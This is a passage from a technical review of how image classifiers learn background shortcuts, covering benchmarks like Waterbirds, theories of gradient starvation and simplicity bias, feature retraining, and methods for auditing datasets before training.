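# Image classifiers that rely on background cues: finding, fixing and preventing failures in use

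## What a background shortcut is and why a good test score can hide it

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cow or camel, or benign mole or melanoma. Developers collect pictures, label each one with its correct class, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. This method works very well, but it has the well-known weakness that the model can learn to rely on the background instead of the object. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, then grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does. A model that responds to grass will appear to recognise cows until someone tests it on a picture of a cow somewhere else.

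Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated background shortcuts with three photographs and a commercial tagging service. For a picture of an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, the most specific animal label was "mammal". Three pictures are too few to show how often such failures happen.

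The *foreground* of a picture is the pixels that belong to the object the classifier should recognise, and the *background* is every other pixel. A *spurious cue* is an image feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. A *shortcut* is a decision rule a trained model has learned that uses a spurious cue in place of the intended features. Training photos full of cows on grass make a shortcut possible, but someone has to test a particular model to find out whether it has learned it.

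### Why a random split cannot expose a shortcut

During training, a loss function scores every prediction, and the score is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model that makes the average of this loss over the *n* training images as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

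Here f(x) is the model's output for image x, y is the label and ℓ is the loss. The formula doesn't restrict which pixels f may use. A rule based on grass counts as equally good as one based on horns and hooves if both give the same average loss, and in practice networks tend to learn whichever is easier.

Developers then test the model on images it did not see in training, which they usually get by splitting one collection at random. A random split is a good check against memorisation, because a model that has merely stored its training images will do badly on new ones, but it cannot reveal a shortcut. If 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, about 95% of the cows in both the training and test parts will too, so the cue works equally well in both.

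*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on any test set with the same layout, so you can't tell from the score which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

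Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Accuracy therefore can't reveal a shortcut unless the test includes some images where the cue appears without its usual label, or the label without its usual cue.

A random test split can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example from text, where the same logic applies. It compares two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. One learned from the raw posts, which contained author names and header lines that happened to go with one group or the other. The other learned from posts with many of those words removed. The first classifier scored higher on the ordinary test split, 94.0%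 to 88.6%, but lower on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, 57.3% to 69.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Waterbirds: 95% right without looking at the bird

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem with a cue of known strength. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the remaining 5% of each on the opposite background.

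A *group* is all the images that share a class and a value of the spurious cue, so two classes and two kinds of scene make four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the sizes of the training groups.

| Group | Training images | Share | Rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | always right |
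| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | always wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | always wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | always right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all 240 images in the two *minority groups*, the groups that are rare in training and in which the cue points to the wrong class. This failure shows up in *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy when each group is scored separately, which is zero for this rule.

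Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to a ResNet-50, a common image network, and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Their test set is balanced, with half the landbirds on land and half on water, and likewise for the waterbirds, so a rule based only on the background would score 50% on the raw test images, and the fault would be obvious. To get the average that an ordinary, skewed test set would have given, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which produced the 97.3%. Weighted the same way, the background rule scores about 95%, a little over two points below the network.

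The same experiments show that average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, standard training gave 95.7% accuracy on average and 21.3% in the worst group. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. Across the three settings, average accuracy varied by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 53. Someone who saw only the averages would think the three classifiers were similarly good.

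In a more recent run of standard training, Roder and Schweighofer reached 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% in the worst group. The 93.6% is plain accuracy on the balanced test set, so it is not directly comparable with the 97.3%. Published Waterbirds averages mix the two conventions, so worst-group figures are safer to compare.

Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set only because they made the images themselves. Otherwise, small samples become a second problem. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would contain about eleven waterbirds on land. With eleven images, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of roughly 15 points, so even a tester who checked that group separately would learn little from the result.

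### The horse and the wolves

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people examined his performances and correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to small changes in posture that people unknowingly make as the taps reach the right number. He had separated the trials in which the cue was available from those in which it was not, and worst-group accuracy uses the same idea. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spurious correlations, is named after the horse.

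The best-known image example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. It comes from the same paper by Ribeiro and colleagues as the newsgroup posts. They made the classifier bad on purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often such rules arise by accident. They picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the model labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

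The experiment measured whether people notice the shortcut. The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They saw ten of the model's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, but more than half of these students did not at first name a very crude shortcut, despite having the right training and two counterexamples in front of them.

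In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues treated separate cases like these as one phenomenon. Besides the cows, their examples included language models that answered from single telltale words, and laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. (The rat example is an anecdote, since its source is a personal communication.) They concluded that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score equally well.

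### Scene context and capture artefacts

The cue in Waterbirds is *scene context*, meaning the place where the object appears, as with cows on grass or wolves on snow. A *capture artefact* is a trace of how somebody took the picture, such as blur, lighting, resolution, a ruler or a hospital marker. Scene context usually reflects some fact about the world, such as cows grazing on grass, while capture artefacts reflect the habits and equipment of the people taking the pictures, which can change suddenly.

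Skin photographs contain many background cues. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled 20,211 close-up images of skin lesions for hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink and adhesive patches. Ruler markings appear in 20.3% of the images from ISIC-2019, a large international collection, but in none from PH2, which comes from a single Portuguese hospital. A classifier that had learned to depend on rulers would lose that cue in PH2. Dark corners appear in 92.0% of the PH2 images and in 1.7% of those in a third collection, Derm7pt.

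A common artefact is a spurious cue only if it correlates with the diagnosis. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) found no strong link between any one of the same seven artefacts and the label. Yet something outside the lesion clearly does carry information. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), researchers blanked out the inside of the lesion, then its border, then any sign of its size, and networks still classified the images much better than chance. The models may combine many weak cues, though the 2020 paper suggests it is more likely that the cues responsible are hard to find. The 2019 result also held when researchers trained the network on one collection and tested it on another, which suggests that two collections can share a bias, and that a good score on a second dataset is weaker reassurance than it seems.

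Some capture artefacts are not visible objects. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) used brain scans from two research collections. Even after careful preprocessing, a classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a scan came from. When the sexes were unevenly spread across the two sites, measured accuracy was too high, and models trained on scans from one site did worse on scans from the other. Tissue slides can also be traced to their source. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified, with 70% accuracy, which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a slide. Features from a network trained to recognise cancer types did so with more than 86% accuracy. The second network may have learned to distinguish institutions as it learned the cancer types, or training on slides may simply have made it better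 at representing every aspect of them.

Where the cue sits determines whether a developer can remove it with a *mask*, a map of which pixels belong to the foreground. A mask can cut away the grass around a cow, but it leaves a scanner's signature in the image because the signature is in the foreground pixels too.

### When context is fair evidence

Using the background is not always a mistake. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although people do much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, criticise researchers who dismiss all frequent pairings of object and background as spurious. Some objects are too small, blurred or ambiguous to identify on their own. The paper cites an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues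 on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which one classifier saw only foregrounds and another only backgrounds. The background classifier was right on nearly 75% of the images that the foreground classifier got wrong. Similarly, the skin researchers hesitated to discard the skin around a lesion because it may hold real diagnostic information. But backgrounds can also mislead, and Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the scenery suggests a snow leopard.

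Two recent papers found that performance drops when the background fits the object poorly, but they differ on whether the most typical background is best. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that object recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. *ContextShift* (2026) tested object detectors, which must also locate the object, and measured fit by how often the object and background occur together. Detection performance peaked at a moderate fit and fell towards both extremes. The papers used different tasks and measures of fit, so their results need not conflict.

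In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but it can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but both follow the moon, so one predicts the other quite well. Of the 287 machine learning papers they surveyed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. In another 104, it was that the cue was irrelevant to the task. The designers of Waterbirds chose to make the same assumption, although on a real ocean, water is decent evidence that a bird is a seabird.

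The Waterbirds arithmetic can help decide when relying on the background is a fault. Let *p* be the share of images in which the background matches the class, in the place where the model will be used. The accuracy of the background rule there is exactly *p*. For a fixed camera over one lake, *p* may stay near its training value for years, and relying on the water is then reasonable unless someone is particularly interested in the exceptions. For a bird rescue centre that photographs gulls on a lawn, *p* could be close to zero. The cue becomes a fault when the model must work where the context changes, or when the rare cases are the ones that matter. Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new conditions they mean. This matters because a correlation may hold in the next city but fail on another continent.

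## Why training settles on the background

A background rule that is right on 95% of the training images has a low average loss. A rule based on the object could be right on all of them and have an even lower loss, yet training often settles on the background. Much of the reason already appears in a classifier with only two weights, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A classifier with two cues

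Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and reduce each image to two numbers. The object cue is 0.2 × y, so it is always right but faint. The background cue has size 1. It has the same sign as the label in 95% of the images and the opposite sign in the other 5%, which are the minority images. The classifier computes

score = w₁ × object cue + w₂ × background cue

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. The *margin* of an image is y × score, so a positive margin means a right answer. The usual loss for two classes, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

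Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. At each step, every image pulls the weights in the direction that would raise its own margin, and the strength of the pull is 1/(1 + e^margin). If both weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every pull is one half. One step with a learning rate of 1 then gives:

w₁ = ½ × 0.2 = 0.1

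w₂ = ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

After a single step, the majority images have a margin of 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47, and the minority images have a margin of 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43, so the classifier is right on 95% of the images and wrong on every minority image.

The background weight climbs past 2.5 within a few dozen training steps and then stalls. By then the majority images have large margins and push the weight up only weakly, so the few minority images, which are badly misclassified, push it down just as strongly. The object weight keeps rising slowly because every image pushes it up. After roughly 600 steps it is large enough to outweigh the background, and the model classifies the minority images correctly.

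In the long run, gradient descent on this loss approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, provided some choice of weights gets every training image right. Up to scale, this solution has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. (Size here means the sum of the squared weights.) With minority images in the training set, there are two conditions:

0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 (majority images)

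0.2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 (minority images)

Adding the two conditions shows that w₁ must be at least 5, and the smallest solution is w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0, which puts no weight on the background. Without minority images, only the first condition remains. The smallest solution is then about w₁ = 0.19 and w₂ = 0.96, which gives a minority image a margin of about −0.92. More training will not fix this, because the training set has no images on which the shortcut fails.

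Standard training on Waterbirds does badly on the worst group, even though the training set has 240 images in which the background doesn't match the type of bird. Given enough training time, even a few such exceptions should be enough to stop a classifier from relying on the background.

### How one cue starves another

Once a network classifies an image correctly using one feature, that image contributes little to the gradient, so little remains to drive the learning of other features. This effect, seen in the example, is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the case where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

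Their simplest experiment used two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

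The accompanying theorem covers two features whose learning is coupled. If the first is stronger than the second, strengthening it further reduces the trained network's response to the second. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model, so it doesn't establish that the same happens in an ordinary image network.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with the digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the training signal from fading, raised accuracy to 68.4%. Both networks had learned the colour, since both scored 9.4% on coloured images with no digit, but the second had also learned to use the shape.

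This is good evidence that confident outputs hinder learning of the second cue, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers tuned the training settings on the test data. They also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time, and a preference for colour was reasonable on the training data.

### Memorised exceptions

A large network can treat a single image as a special case, which the two-weight classifier can't do. To add this ability to the example, suppose there are 100 training images, five of them minority images, and each of the 100 also has a private feature of size 1 that no other image shares, such as a particular pattern of noise. The smallest weights that fit all 100 images are now about 2.2 on the object, 0.5 on the background, and 1.1 on the private feature of each minority image. A new minority image has none of those private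 features, so its margin is about 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06, and the classifier gets it wrong.

With 1,000 images and the same 5% share of exceptions, the object weight is about 4.4 and the background weight about 0.1, and the model classifies new minority images correctly. Each memorised exception adds to the total size of the weights, while a large object weight helps classify every image. With enough exceptions, learning the object therefore requires a smaller total than memorising them.

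Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, made a similar argument for an object cue that is noisy instead of faint. A model that uses the background has to memorise only the minority images, while one that uses a noisy object cue has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set. If minority images are rare enough, the background solution has smaller weights, so training settles on it. They proved that a sufficiently large linear model misclassifies at least two thirds of some group under certain conditions on the noise and when at least 2,000 in every 2,001 training images belong to the majority.

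If this argument is right, larger models should do worse on minority groups because they can memorise more. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training networks of different widths on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images from the worst group. The widest networks made no errors in training but misclassified more than 60% of new images from that group. On Waterbirds, they varied the size of a simpler classifier built on features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while classifiers large enough to fit every training image did no better than 42.4%.

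Using a small model does not fix the problem by itself, because worst-group error was high at every model size when minority groups were not given extra weight. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group, so the harm from larger models depends on exceptions being rare.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looked for where in the network the memorising happens and traced the high training accuracy on minority images to a small share of the neurons. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on minority groups but barely changed it on majority groups.

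### Simple cues and available cues

In the example, early training favors the background cue because it is five times as large as the object cue. Cue sizes aren't given for real images, but researchers have proposed several properties that could give a cue the same early advantage.

Training may settle on the background because it is the simpler cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a cue as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces in its boundary to make the best use of it. They built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a small colour photograph in the other. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Randomly swapping the photographs did not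 change their outputs, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more accurate. In another of their datasets, the simple cue needed only a single straight cut to separate the classes with 95% accuracy, while each of the other cues needed six cuts and gave 100%. The networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised most of the points the simple cue misclassified. When the data did not contain the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

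These datasets are artificial, and it is a hypothesis that real backgrounds are "simple" in this sense. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader idea than simplicity, a cue's *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper distinguishes this from the cue's *predictivity*, meaning how reliably it indicates the label. Simplicity can make a cue more available, and so can size. In the two-cue example, the object is more predictive (100% to 95%), but the background is more available.

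To vary the two separately, they drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each shape indicate the class. An 18-layer image network preferred the larger shape when both were equally reliable, and also when the larger one was less reliable. The preference was weak in linear models and grew with the depth of the network. Their theory gives an approximate formula for a network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

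availability × μ

where μ is a measure of predictivity, about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 0.39 for one that is right 65% of the time. By this formula, a cue that is four times as available and right only 65% of the time (4 × 0.39 = 1.56) outweighs an equally simple one that is right 90% of the time. In a linear network the difference disappears, much as the two-weight classifier eventually drops the background when there are exceptions to learn from.

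Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird was 99% reliable and varied the background's reliability. The networks used the background more than an ideal statistical classifier would. Some reliance on it would be justified if both cues were noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved, for a regression model, that a spurious cue can improve performance on data like the training data. But when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background, accuracy on mismatched images rose. None of these changes made the background less predictive of the class, so predictivity alone can't explain why the networks relied on it so much.

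If size matters this much, classifiers should be most prone to background shortcuts when objects are small. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this in *Corner Cases* using ImageNet, where objects tend to sit near the centre and fill about half the picture on average. They cut out each object along its bounding box, filled the hole with generated scenery, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another image. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the strongest of the five networks in their main comparison, which scores 85.9% on the unedited images.

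| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

Small objects are harder to recognise on any background, so isolating the background's effect means comparing objects of the same size on their own backgrounds and on random ones. For centred objects, a random background lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points when the object filled a quarter of the image and by 39 when it filled a sixteenth. Position matters less than size. On backgrounds chosen because they strongly suggest another class, accuracy for the smallest objects in the corner fell to 1.0%, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to zero.

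Data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, did not solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained with several strong forms of augmentation was more accurate on ordinary images than one trained without them (80.3% versus 76.1%), but less accurate on the smallest corner objects with random backgrounds (4.5% versus 7.0%). The exact figures may not hold for real photographs of small objects, because the pasted rectangles look unnatural and include a little of their original background.

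### How far the explanations compete

Most of these accounts describe different stages of the same process. Availability, including simplicity, determines which cue the network learns first. Starvation then slows learning of the other cue, and memorisation removes the errors that would eventually correct the rule. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) combines availability and starvation. It found that networks trained on texture images relied either on a few coarse patterns or on many fine ones. The fine patterns were more predictive, but the coarse ones dominated learning once a network had begun to use them.

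Accounts differ on whether memorisation is necessary, and recent theory suggests that it isn't. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that sees fresh data at every step, so it has no fixed set of exceptions to memorise. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label most of the time. Early in training, the network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially, from a much higher starting point than its reliance on the true rule. The large margins this produces then suppress learning of the true rule. If exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero on the exceptions, even when there is enough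 data to learn the true rule in the shortcut's absence.

When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the true rule can overtake the shortcut later in training, as it did in simulations with enough exceptions. In a simplified version of the theory, the spurious cue stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. For 5% this is 2.9, close to where the background weight stalls in the two-cue example. The full proof covers only the case where the share of exceptions approaches zero.

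*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) found the same recovery in experiments with unlimited fresh data. Simpler or more reliable spurious cues made the network slower to learn the true rule, but it eventually learned the rule perfectly, even when the cue was right 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse final performance. Longer training with new examples where the cue is wrong can therefore undo starvation, but a network trained repeatedly on the same few exceptions may memorise them before it learns the rule.

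*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and its errors. A shortcut is short to describe, but its errors add up as the dataset grows, until a longer rule with fewer errors gives a shorter total description. The two-cue example behaves the same way between 100 and 1,000 images. The theory also predicts cases where more data hurts by making a complicated but unreliable feature of the surroundings worth learning.

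### Object features often survive in the network

Despite starvation, a network with a shortcut has often learned a fair amount about the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

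| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data contained no exceptions, and it misclassified most images in its worst group. On grey it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained only on grey. It had the features it needed, but the last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave the background too much weight. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data shows how much usable information the earlier layers hold. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that doing this on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy after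 standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained to protect its worst group ended up at 90%, so its advantage had come mostly from weighting the features better.

All of these Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and some of their knowledge of birds presumably came from there. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining strongly affects the quality of the features. It isn't always essential, though. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple half predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, they could identify the complex half from the network's features with high accuracy. When the simple half always predicted the label, they could still do this if the complex half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

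Even with that failure, the information may still be present. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-photograph task and reported that networks do respond to the photograph if one keeps only their highest-ranked spectral components.

Noise is another limit. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), standard training learns the object features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Otherwise, training on the task can make the object features worse. The features themselves may also be too weak when objects are small. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on their altered images, it reached 57.6% accuracy on the hardest groups, which had small objects on random backgrounds. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data raised this only to 59.8%.

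## Checking a dataset before training

A classifier can learn to rely on a background cue only if the dataset contains one, and developers can look for such cues before they train a large model. The checks in this section start with those that take the least effort. They can show only that a shortcut is possible.

### Listing how each class was collected

The first check needs only a spreadsheet, in which the developer records the site, device, date, photographer and kind of background for every image. The developer then counts how often each value appears in each class. If one class has a value that no other class shares, a model could identify that class without recognising the object.

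PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,305 leaf photographs, has a class that a classifier could identify from the background alone. Each of its 38 classes pairs a crop with a disease or with "healthy". *Meta-Album* (2023), a benchmark assembled from existing image collections, reports that the photographers used a grey background for every class except corn with common rust, which they photographed on black. The Meta-Album curators left that class out of their version.

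Details about how images were taken are easily lost as a dataset passes from one user to the next. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, describes leaves photographed outdoors with a single camera, on sunny or cloudy days. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) describes the same pictures as taken under controlled laboratory conditions. The difference matters because daylight can change between classes. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* proposes a structured summary of a dataset's metadata, limitations and risks, which can help preserve such details.

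Pictures from the web are harder to trace. The 2026 review describes PlantDoc, a collection of 2,569 plant images, many of them watermarked, mostly from the internet and partly from laboratories. A developer using such a collection can at least count the watermarks and source websites in each class, since a site that specialises in one crop could have its watermark on most pictures of that crop.

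It also helps to compare the recorded attributes with each other. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives the example that the choice of slide scanner should not differ between age groups, although diagnoses may well differ.

### Training on pixels that cannot contain the answer

Some cues don't appear in the records. To look for them, a developer can hide the object in each image and train a simple model on what remains. If the model still predicts the label, something other than the object reveals it. The skin experiments that blanked out the lesion used this method, and Noyan's test of PlantVillage used an even simpler version.

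Noyan reduced each 256 × 256 image to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. These pixels show the background colour and some effect of the lighting, but no sign of disease. He then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on these pixels from 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. The model classified 49.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 classes. The same test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, gave 11.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

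Random guessing with equal odds for each class is too low a baseline when classes differ in size, because a model can do better by always predicting the largest class. About 11% of MNIST images show the digit 1, which probably explains the small excess over chance on that dataset. PlantVillage's largest class, oranges with citrus greening, makes up about 10% of the collection, so 49.0% is still far above what a model would get by always predicting that class. Developers can get a fairer baseline by shuffling the labels and retraining the same model.

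Noyan blames capture artefacts, since a sheet of grey paper has no natural connection to any disease. In that case, removing the background would not be enough, because light and focus affect the leaf as well as the paper. To test this, Noyan trained random forests on a single number per image, its blur.

| Part of the image used to measure blur | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 11.7% |
| Leaf only | 10.0% |
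| Background only | 10.8% |

Removing the background made little difference to the scores, and Noyan concludes that doing so does not remove the bias. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it because they are close to what a model would get by always predicting the largest class. A blur measure also responds to fine detail in the leaf itself, which can differ between species and diseases.

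Colour casts are a better reason to expect artefacts in the leaf pixels, because they tint the leaf as well as the background. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, found very strong colour casts in some parts of PlantVillage. They corrected the casts when they removed the backgrounds, and the accuracy of their best network fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The network may have recognised the diseases, or the cut-out leaves may still have contained other artefacts.

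A score at chance level doesn't show that a dataset is free of background cues, because eight border pixels would miss a ruler in the middle of the picture. A high score can also mislead if the object isn't fully hidden, for example when a leaf reaches the edge of the frame and its pixels end up in the sample. It is therefore worth looking at some of the reduced images before drawing conclusions.

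A variant of the test keeps the whole picture but replaces the label with something the picture can't show. Dartmouth Health described a model that seemed to tell from knee X-rays whether people drink beer. Knees don't show whether someone drinks beer, so a model that predicts it must be using something correlated with beer drinking, such as where or how a hospital took the X-ray.

### Ranking the recorded attributes by risk

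A dataset may have dozens of recorded attributes, many at least slightly correlated with the label. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a method for deciding which attributes to examine first. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

G-AUDIT scores each attribute on two properties. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute needs both to act as a shortcut. For example, a patient's postcode may predict the diagnosis, but an image classifier can't use it if nothing in the image reveals it.

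Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the classes, where p is each class's share of the images. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. In the Waterbirds training set, the label has an entropy of 0.78 bits. Knowing whether the background is land or water reduces this to 0.24 bits, so the background has a utility of 0.54 bits, or 69% of the label's entropy. The calculation requires only the table of group sizes.

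Measuring an attribute's detectability requires training a network. The developer splits the dataset into parts, usually three, and trains the network to predict the attribute from the images in all but one part. The network then predicts the attribute for each image in the part left out. The developer repeats this process, leaving out a different part each time, until every image has a prediction, written Â.

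Counting how often Â is right would be misleading. If most malignant lesions were photographed with a ruler, a network could recognise malignancy and guess "ruler" without ever detecting one. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT, therefore measured the information that the prediction shares with the true attribute once the label is known:

detectability = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

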